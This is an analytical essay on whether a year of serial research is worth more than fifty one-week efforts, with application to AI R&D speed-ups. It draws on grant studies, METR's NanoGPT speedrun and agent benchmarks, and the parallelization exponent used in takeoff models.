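Research grants allow a comparison between shorter and longer periods of work, and the best-known study found a large difference. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared two groups of biomedical scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, had appointed one group between 1993 and 1995, typically for five years, and usually renewed the appointments at least once. The other group had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mostly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, whose grants typically ran for three to five years.

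Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited one per cent, after adjusting for differences in the scientists' earlier records. The HHMI scientists' output was similar to the comparison group's for the first few years and exceeded it only four or five years after their appointment.

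However, HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, which could explain part of the gap. Its appointees had written more highly cited papers than the comparison group, and their output was unusually high just before their appointment. To address this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI appointees, and compared how each scientist's output changed over time. These methods can adjust for differences that appear in the publication record, but not for a jury's ability to recognise, from interviews or reputation, who was about to do remarkable work.

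HHMI also gave its scientists more freedom to fail. It funded people instead of projects, so they could abandon a disappointing idea without asking permission, and its first review was lenient. Scientists' recent output had little effect on whether they passed that review, but a clear effect on whether they passed the second. HHMI scientists published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Choosing better scientists wouldn't explain those extra failures, which suggests that HHMI support led people to take more risks. But HHMI gave scientists both more time to recover from a failure and less reason to fear losing their grant over one, and either could explain the extra risk-taking.

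Azoulay and colleagues open with a case where the length of an ordinary grant didn't seem to be the obstacle. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, was hopeless and advised dropping it. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway and had strong results within four years. The NIH renewed the grant, and the work later won a Nobel Prize. Capecchi believed, though, that failure would have ended his funding abruptly.

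Start-up costs are too small to explain the difference in output. Moving from three-year to five-year grants would raise yearly output by 39 per cent only if a laboratory lost about a year and a half at the start of every grant. Laboratories lose far less than that, because their staff, equipment and unfinished experiments usually remain when one grant replaces another. The two funders' terms have also become more alike, with five years for the standard NIH grant and seven for HHMI, according to the science blog Nintil. Comparing appointments of different lengths within HHMI doesn't isolate the effect of time either, because the institute gave assistant professors three years, associate professors five and full professors seven, so the scientists would also differ in seniority.

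A survey about hypothetical grants can separate the value of time from other factors. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 American professors how large a longer grant would have to be for them to like it as much as a shorter grant of a stated size. They varied the sizes and lengths at random. On average, professors would give up about $57,000, or 7 per cent of the average grant, for an extra year. By the same estimate, they valued doubling a grant's length about as much as making it 23 per cent larger.

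In a separate question, Myers and Tham described a single grant and asked professors how it would change their research. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, and made those with permanent jobs more willing to take risks. But for the differences in grant length and size that real funders consider, the share of professors choosing a given change moved by only one or two percentage points.

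Only 3.3 per cent of the professors invited completed the survey, though Myers and Tham found few large differences between respondents and other professors. The questions were hypothetical, and what people say they prefer may not match what makes them productive. Most respondents also expected money from other sources, so the end of one grant wouldn't have ended their research.

Even taken at face value, professors' lack of interest in longer grants is weak evidence about what a single week is worth. Suppose a project needs three months to get going. Extending its grant from three and a half years to eight raises the useful share of the time from 93 to 97 per cent. A professor with that start-up time could reasonably prefer a little more money to a lot more time, even though she would achieve nothing in a one-week project.

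In 2015 the NIH introduced grants that traded money for time. Myers and Tham estimate that these lasted about 30 per cent longer than standard grants and gave researchers 10 to 20 per cent less money in total. Their survey implies that the average professor would accept a cut of only about 8 per cent for that much extra time. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about science funding, unpublished NIH data from 2022 showed "slightly higher productivity" among scientists with the new grants than among comparable scientists with standard ones. That is consistent with a modest benefit from longer funding, but the new grants also gave scientists more freedom to change direction, so, as in the HHMI comparison, the effects of length and freedom can't be separated.

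Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of short grants with milestones can provide most of the benefits of a long one. It points out that even projects as long as the Human Genome Project produced results that funders could assess along the way. If so, the length of each contract matters much less than whether the same people can carry on with the same work. SlowCorp's staff can't carry on when their week ends, so they are much worse off than a scientist who expects to renew her short grant.

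The four- or five-year delay before HHMI scientists pulled ahead is more relevant to the step from one year to fifty. Some of the HHMI scientists Azoulay and colleagues interviewed had started new lines of work, such as studying a different disease or using a different laboratory animal, and others had waited for their first renewal before doing so. If changes like these caused the delay, a one-year effort would end before their benefits made up for the time spent on them. But the delay has the same possible explanations as the rest of the HHMI result, so it only weakly supports a large advantage from AutomatedCorp's fifty years.

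### Which costs matter for a week?

Most of the measured losses of time are far too small to affect a comparison between a week and a year. The table counts each loss once, at the start of the period, and uses an eight-hour working day.

| Start-up cost | Basis | Weeks that equal one year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Usual figure for resuming programming | 50.3 |
| 30 minutes | Exceeded in about 30 per cent of Parnin and Rugaber's sessions | 50.6 |
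| 2 hours | Slow starts that Parnin and Rugaber noticed on some days | 52.6 |
| Gradual rise to full speed over one month | Assumption for a newcomer | 384 |
| Gradual rise to full speed over three months | Assumption for a newcomer | 1,056 |
| A month of training before any output | Brooks's example | The week yields nothing |

Forecasters can therefore ignore the time it takes to resume familiar work after a short break. That time would have to be about fifteen times the usual 15 minutes to raise the ratio by a tenth. Someone who works fifty scattered weeks also loses little time if the gaps are short. At half an hour per return, 49 returns take about three days out of 250. After a gap of several months, a person may have forgotten so much that returning resembles joining a project, but the studies of interruptions didn't cover absences that long.

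Learning a new project could easily take the whole week. If SlowCorp's staff already know the code and the open problems, these studies suggest that a year is worth only slightly more than fifty of their weeks. If they are newcomers, it could be worth hundreds. The estimates for newcomers are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the ratio to be near fifty. Someone who worked up steadily to full speed over just one week would do two and a half days' work in that week, which makes the year worth 99 such weeks.

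The hardest case to judge is an experienced researcher who starts on a new question in a codebase she already knows. She doesn't have to learn the tools, but she has to read earlier work, choose an approach and set up her first experiment. This could plausibly take her as little as one day, which would make the year worth 62 one-week efforts, or as many as four, which would make it worth 246. None of these studies measured that kind of start, which is probably the closest match to what SlowCorp's staff would do on their first Monday. The human evidence therefore leaves the size of the correction most uncertain in the case forecasters most need to estimate.

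## When do diminishing returns make a year worth less than fifty weeks?

The ratios above fifty all assume that a useful day in November yields as much as a useful day in February. On a single problem it often yields less, because people take the easier gains first. An exponent, α, adds these diminishing returns to the fixed-cost formula:

Y(T) = k × (T − s)^α

Here T is still the length of the period in days, s is the start-up cost and k is a constant. With α = 1, every useful day yields the same. With α = 0.7, doubling the useful time raises output by 62 per cent instead of 100. A year is then worth

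((250 − s)/(5 − s))^α

one-week efforts. With a start-up cost of one day and α = 0.7, that comes to about 18, whereas the start-up cost alone would give 62.

The two forces cancel when the expression equals fifty, which happens at α = ln 50 / ln((250 − s)/(5 − s)).

| Start-up cost (days) | Break-even α | Weeks that equal one year if α = 0.9 | Weeks that equal one year if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
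| 0 | 1 | 34 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 37 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 41 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 63 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 142 | 47 |

An exponent of 0.95 is easier to judge as a decline in daily output. If a researcher needs a day to get started, a year is worth the same as fifty one-week efforts when her daily output at the end of the year is 20% lower than at the end of her first week. Few people would notice such a slow decline. If she needs two and a half days to get started, her daily output would have to fall by 50% for the two to be equal, and if she needs four days, by 80%.

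Diminishing returns also affect the step from one year to fifty years, where a start-up time of a few days hardly matters. With a start-up time of one day and the break-even exponent, a year is worth exactly fifty one-week efforts, but fifty years are worth only about 41 one-year efforts. If α is the same over both steps, AutomatedCorp gains less over NormalCorp than NormalCorp gains over SlowCorp.

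### Fifty weeks on one problem or on fifty

The figure of 18 comes from comparing a year's work with a researcher's first week on a fresh problem. Fifty people working in a relay can't all have such a week, because everyone after the first inherits a problem from which others have already taken the easiest gains. Depletion slows the relay as much as it slows one person working alone. If each person loses a day to start-up, the relay supplies 200 useful days and the lone researcher supplies 249. With α = 0.7, her year then yields 17 per cent more than their fifty weeks combined.

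When fifty people each have a fresh problem, they take the easy gains from all fifty and together produce nearly three times as much as one researcher who spends a year on a single problem. But she could change problems too. If she spends t days on each, she works on 250/t problems and gets (t − s)^α from each one. Her total is highest when t = s/(1 − α), which is 3.3 days in this example.

| How people spend the time (s = 1 day, α = 0.7) | Average one-week efforts that equal one year |
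|---|---|
| The year goes on one problem; each week goes on a fresh one | 18 |
| The year goes on a new problem every 3.3 days; each week goes on a fresh one | 51 |
| The year and a fifty-person relay both go on the same problem | 58 |

Diminishing returns make one researcher's year worth less than fifty people's separate weeks only when she has to stay on one problem or when good problems run short. Otherwise, she can match them by taking a new problem every week, provided she starts each one as quickly as they would. An AI company can move staff between parts of the training process, so diminishing returns affect it less than a team with a single target, but they still affect it if the easy gains are running out everywhere.

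### What counts as progress

In July 2026 METR published a study of the NanoGPT speedrun that estimated how the returns to people's effort changed as they kept working on one problem. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

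METR asked two of the most prolific contestants how long six of their records had taken. They remembered spending about 142 hours in total for a combined gain of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent because they were too low for the six records it could check. Its final estimate was about 16 hours per 1 per cent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

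The early gains were much cheaper, at about $200 per 1 per cent, largely because contestants were importing techniques others had already developed. After about the nineteenth record the cost stopped rising, even though contestants cut the remaining time by another 57 per cent. The two contestants said that experience hadn't made improvements quicker to find. Their tools and intuition got better, but fewer ideas remained, and these effects roughly offset each other.

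Whether this steady stretch shows diminishing returns depends on the unit. At the same rate, one person working a full year of 2,000 hours, somewhat more than the total work METR attributes to the steady stretch, would make 125 successive gains of 1 per cent, compared with two and a half in a 40-hour week.

| Measure of progress | One week | One year | Weeks that equal one year |
|---|---|---|---|
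| Training time saved | 2.5% | 72% | 29 |
| Successive gains of 1 per cent | 2.5 | 125 | 50 |
| Extra training runs possible in the same time | 2.5% | 251% | 99 |

The work is identical in all three rows. Each 1 per cent improvement saves fewer seconds as the training time shrinks, but adds more speed because the speed is already higher. Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress proportionally, and the middle row comes closest to that. On that measure, the speedrun's later stage shows no diminishing returns, so a year would be worth more than fifty weeks if each new effort lost even a little time getting started.

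The answer changes if we count finished projects. The six records took an average of 24 hours each, much of it spent on ideas that failed. At that pace, someone who already knew the code would finish one record in a week and 83 in a year. A newcomer might finish none in a week, since one contestant needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the program and the submission process.

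The value of rare, large discoveries is harder to measure. In October 2024 a contestant's new training method, Muon, cut the training time by 21 per cent, as much as 23 ordinary gains of 1 per cent. Developers of far larger models later adopted it, so the seconds it saved in the contest understate its value. If such a discovery is equally likely on every useful day, the expected number grows in proportion to useful days. A year is then worth 62 one-week efforts if each effort, long or short, loses its first day to getting started. It is worth more if these discoveries require months of familiarity with a problem. Muon's timing doesn't show whether they do, because it came early in the contest, when the easier gains were also still available.

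METR calls its estimates of the effort behind each record highly uncertain. For one record, the contestant remembered 40 hours of work, while the language model estimated about seven. The estimates also omit most background thinking, which one of the two contestants put at about 500 hours over 18 records. Including it would roughly double the hours for his records. An error that applies equally to every record wouldn't affect the ratio between a year and a week, but an error that grows from record to record would. If background thinking took longer as ideas ran out, the effort was rising even though METR's estimates show it as steady. METR doubts that the effort would stay level over a wider range of speeds. The speedrun also had 38 contributors, some of whom may have brought fresh ideas that one person working alone for a year would have lacked.

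### Why AI agents slow down sooner

In early tests, AI agents showed sharply diminishing returns. RE-Bench, released in 2024, has seven open-ended research tasks, such as making code run faster on a chip. Its human scores come from 71 eight-hour attempts by more than 60 experts. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

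The human score at 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, because RE-Bench calculates the budget as the time limit per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. The score shows that experts gain a lot from extra attempts, but it doesn't measure what one expert would achieve in four days.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of continuous work. It compared how well agents and people with doctoral training in machine learning could reproduce the results of published papers from scratch. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time, and after a week only the best of the three continued. OpenAI's o1 model led at first but hardly improved after its first hour, even when it ran for 36 hours. The people's scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still absorbing the paper, but passed o1's after 24 hours. On three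 of the papers, the people scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1.

The combined formula predicts this slow start and long climb for someone who needs considerable time to get started and then has mildly diminishing returns. But the test favoured people in some ways. Only the strongest attempt on each paper continued, and participants could use AI assistants. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that people also had four times as long as the agents. Extra time would have done little for o1 because it levelled off so early, though joelbkr expected the models of April 2026 to make better use of it.

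Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start fast and then stall. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an agent can reach only the low ones, which are a share h of the total. Both find the remaining apples within their reach at a constant rate, r_H for the person and r_A for the agent. After the person has spent x_H and the agent x_A, the share of apples left on the tree is

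h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which the agent and the person both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can reach. Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as the person, at a rate of 0.2 per week compared with 0.02. Each works on a separate, identical tree.

| Time spent | Apples picked by the person | Apples picked by the agent |
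|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 5% |
| 17 weeks | 29% | 29% |
| 50 weeks | 63% | 30% |

A year of the person's work is worth about 32 times as much as their first week. A year of the agent's work is worth only five to six times as much as its first week, because hardly any apples remain within its reach after the first few months. If a second agent of the same kind started after the first had worked on the tree for 17 weeks, it would find only about 1 per cent of the apples left to pick. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent may match one person for a limited time even if two agents would not match two people. A company should therefore use agents for as long as they yield more per dollar, then go back to paying people.

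It is unclear how long that limited time lasts. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the improvements agents could find as of March 2026 were equivalent to about one week of professional work. In another, they estimate around a month, which they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence.

The person in this model also faces diminishing returns if progress means apples picked. If progress means the proportional fall in apples remaining, her year is worth exactly fifty weeks, because she removes the same fraction every week. This resembles the later stage of the speedrun. Her year can't be worth more than that on either measure, because the model has no start-up cost and finding one apple never makes another easier to find. In research, however, one discovery can lead to others. In November 2024 a speedrun contestant cut training time by 8 per cent by adapting a design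 from computer vision, and later records kept building on it. Such discoveries add new apples to the tree, which raises the return on later weeks. Cunningham and Shetty recognise that human discoveries make further discoveries possible, but leave this out of the model.

### Do people still gain more from larger budgets?

METR's speedrun study also tested six models as agents, each starting from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to about $10,000. METR calculated an expenditure horizon for each model, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The person is the better buy only above that budget.

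GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so people overtook even the best agent in about half a working week.

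These horizons depend heavily on what a human improvement costs.

| Assumed cost of a 1 per cent gain by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments on rented chips made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, while METR's figure for people covers only their time. The agents also started from a program that already included improvements made with AI, so other agents had probably found some of the easiest improvements. METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had slowed so much. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain, so spending fifty times as much would add that gain fewer than six times.

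Accounting for the quality of the agents' work would shorten their horizons further. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer liked some of them, including a faster way to load data that GPT-5.5 found by timing each training step, but described most as "fiddling with knobs".

METR concluded that people still gained more than agents from larger budgets. A two-week programming contest from 2022 shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour attempts at its problem, improving quickly for a few hours and then levelling off. The highest-placed human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days and finished well ahead. Picking contestants by their final position exaggerates this contrast, since people who stopped improving early were less likely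 to finish near the top.

Neither result settles whether a year of one person's research is worth more than fifty one-week efforts. If people overtake agents as budgets grow, their returns must fall more slowly than agents' do, but they could still fall fast enough to cancel the benefit of starting up once instead of fifty times. The results matter more for forecasts that rely on present-day agents. An agent that runs out of ideas after the equivalent of a week would waste most of fifty years of serial time. Greenblatt and Lifland avoid this problem by assuming that AutomatedCorp's researchers are as good as the best humans.

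Newer models may already have moved the crossing point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the same month, describes a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

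That is a 1.8-fold time saving, but not necessarily 1.8 times as much progress. If α were 0.7 on this task and start-up took no time, working 1.8 times as fast would yield only about 1.5 times the progress in the same eight hours. Everyone in the pilot worked with an agent, so we can't tell from the result whether people or agents working alone gain more from extra time. METR expects its expenditure horizon to stop being meaningful eventually, because there may be no budget at which people overtake an agent whose returns fall no faster than theirs.

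## What is lost when many people work at once instead of one person for longer?

If each person needs a day to get started, one person working for a year supplies 249 useful days, and fifty people working for a week each supply 200. The year is ahead by only about a quarter if a day of the group's work is worth as much as a day of hers. But she can use each day's findings the next day throughout the year, while people working in the same week can't use results their colleagues won't have until Friday. The group also duplicates some findings and spends part of the week telling each other what they are doing.

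### The same discovery many times over

Suppose 20 improvements to a training method are within reach, all equally easy to find, and anyone who looks for a week finds one of them at random. Fifty people who each look for a week will find 18 or 19 different improvements on average, because some of them find the same ones. Five hundred people would find all 20, so ten times the labour adds one or two improvements. One person who never looks for the same thing twice gets all 20 in 20 weeks. She then has 30 weeks left for whatever those improvements have made possible.

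Some ideas are more obvious than others, which makes duplication worse because many people try the obvious one first. Better information can add to the problem. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) describes how a firm that pools its analysts' reports may rank its projects more accurately but then put too much of its laboratory capacity into the top one. The proposed remedy is to keep the shared ranking but assign people to different projects. A manager could do this for fifty people at the start of the week and avoid most of the duplication, as long as there are fifty directions each worth a week of work.

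When fifty people try different approaches at once, they lose the chance to stop after the first success. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analysed projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Suppose there are fifty approaches, each takes one person a week, and each has a 5 per cent chance of working. Fifty people trying them all at once have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. One person trying them in turn has the same chance over the year, but she can stop at the first success, so she needs only 18.5 weeks on average. The group finishes in one week but uses 2.7 times as much labour.

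Parallel work can be worth its losses if it finishes sooner. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled this choice for RAND, a research organisation studying the US Air Force's development programmes. RAND had concluded that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development, and the case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. Comparing a person-year with fifty person-weeks holds labour equal and gives no credit for finishing early.

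### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't start until other work has finished. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how much this limits the gain from extra workers.

Take a project that needs 250 days of one person's time. For 25 of those days she works through a chain of steps that each depend on the last: she chooses an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next. The other 225 days are work that people can divide, such as writing code and testing variants. Fifty people need

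25 + 225/50 = 29.5 days.

They finish about 8.5 times as fast as she would, instead of fifty times. In general, if a share f of the work forms a chain and n people divide the rest equally, the project takes f + (1 − f)/n of the original time, so

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/n).

As n grows, (1 − f)/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. Here that is ten, however many people join.

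Fifty people working for a week each have 250 person-days, exactly what this project takes. But the chain of steps that must be done in order takes five weeks, so after one week they are at most a fifth of the way through it. Even a shorter chain would stop them from finishing, because they can do 250 days' work in five days only if they can divide all of it.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the share that nobody can divide. It also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterargument that people with more workers take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones faster. Suppose the fifty people choose a broad project in which only half a day's work must be done in sequence, and divide the rest evenly over the other four and a half days of the week. They do what would take one person 225.5 days, and lose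 only about a tenth of their labour.

The loss therefore depends on whether AI research at a given moment is deep, with long chains of dependent steps, or wide, with many independent questions. A commenter on the slow-corporations thought experiment suggested using simple models of research as a network of steps to settle this. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to what can be learned from how far AI companies already divide their work and from what economists typically find. Leading companies employ thousands of people and keep hiring, which is some evidence that the research is wide, but it doesn't show how much more each person would achieve with fewer colleagues and more time.

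### Keeping fifty people informed

Brooks observed that communication grows roughly with the square of a team's size, because every pair of people may need to talk. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs. If each pair needs ten minutes a week, everyone spends just over eight hours talking, or about one day in five. With a 40-hour week, n people have

n × (40 − (n − 1)/6)

hours left for other work. That comes to about 1,590 hours for fifty people and 2,420 for 120. Beyond that, each newcomer takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes, and 240 people have only 40 hours left between them, the same as one person alone.

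Sensible companies form small teams and have a few people pass information between them, which takes far fewer conversations than having everyone talk to everyone else. But people then know less about what other teams are doing, so they are more likely to duplicate work or make changes that don't fit together.

AI agents that write code have the same difficulty. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested a system in which agents must claim the parts of a program they intend to change before writing anything. In a test on 30 pairs of tasks, more than twice as many pairs succeeded with the system's simpler version as when agents worked side by side without constraints, and the results matched those of agents working one after the other. It did this by making nearly all the agents take turns, even when their tasks didn't conflict, which gave up most of the benefit of having two agents. A more selective version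 allowed more simultaneous work, but in more than half of the runs it blocked changes that agents hadn't declared in advance.

### One exponent for all the losses

Forecasters usually summarise these losses with the parallelization exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred people are equivalent to one person working ten times as fast, because 100^0.5 = 10.

The exponent comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, the growth rate was proportional to the amount of research. As Trammell recounts in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen greatly over the previous century while economic growth had not sped up. Jones proposed instead that

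new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers "step on each other's toes", and doubling their number less than doubles the year's ideas. The exponent φ separately describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. In models of this family, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) explains, more intensive research leads to a higher level of technology but not to permanently faster growth.

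To apply λ to fifty people who work for a week, count them as one person who works 50^λ times as fast for the days left after start-up. With a start-up cost of s days, a person-year is then worth

(250 − s) / (50^λ × (5 − s))

times as much labour as the fifty person-weeks together. The table uses a start-up cost of one day.

| λ | Speed of one person equal to the fifty | Their week, in days of one person's work | Value of a person-year relative to the fifty person-weeks |
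|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 62 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 42 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 28 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 13 | 19 |

Start-up costs account for very little of this. They make the year worth 1.245 times the fifty weeks, and working simultaneously multiplies that ratio by 3.2 at λ = 0.7 or 10.5 at λ = 0.4. Start-up costs matter as much only when they take up most of the week. At four days per person, they make the year worth 4.9 times the fifty weeks, before any penalty for working simultaneously.

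Diminishing returns to time reduce the year's advantage but don't eliminate it. If everyone works on the same problem and α is 0.7, as in the earlier example, the year yields 2.6 times as much as the fifty weeks at λ = 0.7 and 6 times as much at λ = 0.4. If the fifty people work on unrelated problems, they hardly get in each other's way, so λ is close to 1 and most of the penalty disappears.

A low λ also makes SlowCorp's small staff less of a disadvantage. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's headcount. Ignoring differences in skill and computing, it works at about a third of NormalCorp's speed if λ is 0.7 and about half if λ is 0.4.

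### How good is the evidence for λ?

Another reader of the thought experiment objected that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights fifty times over. Greenblatt replied that even if λ were 0.4, AutomatedCorp's fifty times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, on top of its existing fiftyfold gain. Greenblatt later described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty to have come up, and believed it came from studies of software engineering but named none, so the figure rests on recollection. If those studies followed teams that were taking on newcomers, as in Brooks's example, the 0.4 already includes some start-up time, and the table's ratio of 13 counts part of the loss twice.

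Elsewhere Greenblatt assumes that λ is about 0.7 for small expansions of a workforce and about 0.3 for large ones. A falling exponent makes sense, since a company presumably fills the most useful roles first. If, for illustration, λ were 0.7 up to a fourfold expansion and 0.3 for any further expansion, fifty people would count as one person working 5.6 times as fast. A person-year would then be worth about 11 times as much as the fifty weeks, close to the result for a constant λ of 0.44.

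Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a value of 0.6. Davidson and Houlden write that they know of no good evidence about the value.

History can't easily supply one, because a falling return to extra researchers looks much like a rising difficulty of research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the growth rate of software is proportional to

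R^λ × S^(−β),

where R is research input, S is the level of software and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose software grows at a steady rate, and doubles twice each time research input doubles. Any pair of values with λ/β = 2 fits that record. One possibility is λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, which makes fifty people equal to one person working 23 times as fast. Another is λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, which makes them equal to one person working less than five times as fast.

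When a human field expands quickly, salaries tend to rise and later recruits may be less able. Economists who measure research effort by spending could mistake both effects for losses from working in parallel. A company that runs more copies of the same AI doesn't have to accept less able ones, so a λ estimated from people could be too low for AI.

### How forecasting models count AI copies

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their model raises the number of copies to the power λ, here 0.6, so 30 copies count as one copy working 7.7 times as fast. The gain in thinking speed counts as the full factor of 30. The model then takes the square root of both gains because the company has no more chips for experiments than before. The extra copies therefore multiply the rate of software progress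 by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of about 15.

The same 900-fold increase in labour is worth more when it takes the form of speed:

| What replaces each human researcher | Software progress if λ = 0.6 | Software progress if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7 times as fast | 3.9 times as fast |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 times as fast | 11 times as fast |
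| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times as fast | 30 times as fast |

Replacing 900 ordinary copies with 30 fast ones doubles the gain if λ is 0.6 and nearly triples it if λ is 0.4. The switch helps more when λ is lower because a company then loses more labour by running many copies at once.

A heavy penalty can even increase the total benefit of automation. Suppose a company replaces 4,000 people with 400 AI copies that are equally skilled and ten times as fast. The total amount of thinking per hour stays the same, but the company works as if its labour had become 10^(1 − λ) times as fast. That is twice as fast if λ is 0.7 and four times as fast if it is 0.4, before allowing for limited chips. With a low λ, the 4,000 people were losing much of their effort to duplication and waiting, and the smaller AI workforce recovers part of it. This argument assumes that a company can freely trade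 numbers for speed, so it weakens if faster copies need more computing for the same amount of thinking, or if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the successor to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The new model also takes the square root of the increase in labour to get the increase in speed (λ = 0.5). Its median estimate was that AI help at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.8 times as much labour, which translates into working about 1.3 times as fast. The model treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, separately. Better taste raises the value of each experiment, so the square root doesn't apply to it.

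Davidson and Houlden express every improvement in software as an equivalent number of extra copies. They estimate, for example, that doubling the efficiency of training is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a "much less natural unit" than the quality of research taste. The choice of unit matters because an error in the conversion grows with every doubling. If AI researchers improve mainly by becoming better at choosing experiments, it is hard to know how many mediocre researchers would make up for one excellent one, or whether any number would.

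METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out much of this detail. If AI does a share f of the work, the model multiplies the human labour supply by 1/(1 − f), so automating 90 per cent of research has the effect of a tenfold workforce. An exponent, λ, then converts that workforce into serial labour. When METR varied the inputs one at a time, the date of 99 per cent automation depended most on how fast automation advances and how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and only modestly on the other inputs. A precise value of λ therefore matters less for predicting when AI will take over research than for predicting how much a larger workforce would achieve afterwards.

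After full automation, λ also affects whether progress keeps accelerating. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth from this feedback fades if λ × η is less than β, where η measures how strongly better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce. With η = 1 and β = 0.5, the feedback could sustain growth if λ were 0.7, but not if it were 0.4.

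That example holds β fixed. If past data fix the ratio of λ to β instead, a lower λ implies a lower β, and the feedback is as likely to continue as before. Davidson and Houlden take this approach, and in their model λ changes only the pace. With their median estimates, each doubling of software initially takes 3.4 per cent less time than the one before, or 1.7 per cent less if λ is half as large.

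### A ceiling on useful numbers

Under the formula, if λ is above zero, a company could make research go as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. At λ = 0.4, working a thousand times as fast would require about 32 million times as many people. Trammell argues that this is implausible, and that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at any moment.

In Trammell's model, effective research equals the research labour and equipment available or the amount that current "parallelization technology" can use, whichever is smaller. That technology includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide work, do it simultaneously and combine the results, such as an accurate factory simulator or software for running teams of AI agents. AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many researchers as NormalCorp, which makes its research 4.8 times as fast at λ = 0.4. If its tools could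 use only 20,000 of its 200,000 researchers at once, its research would be only 1.9 times as fast.

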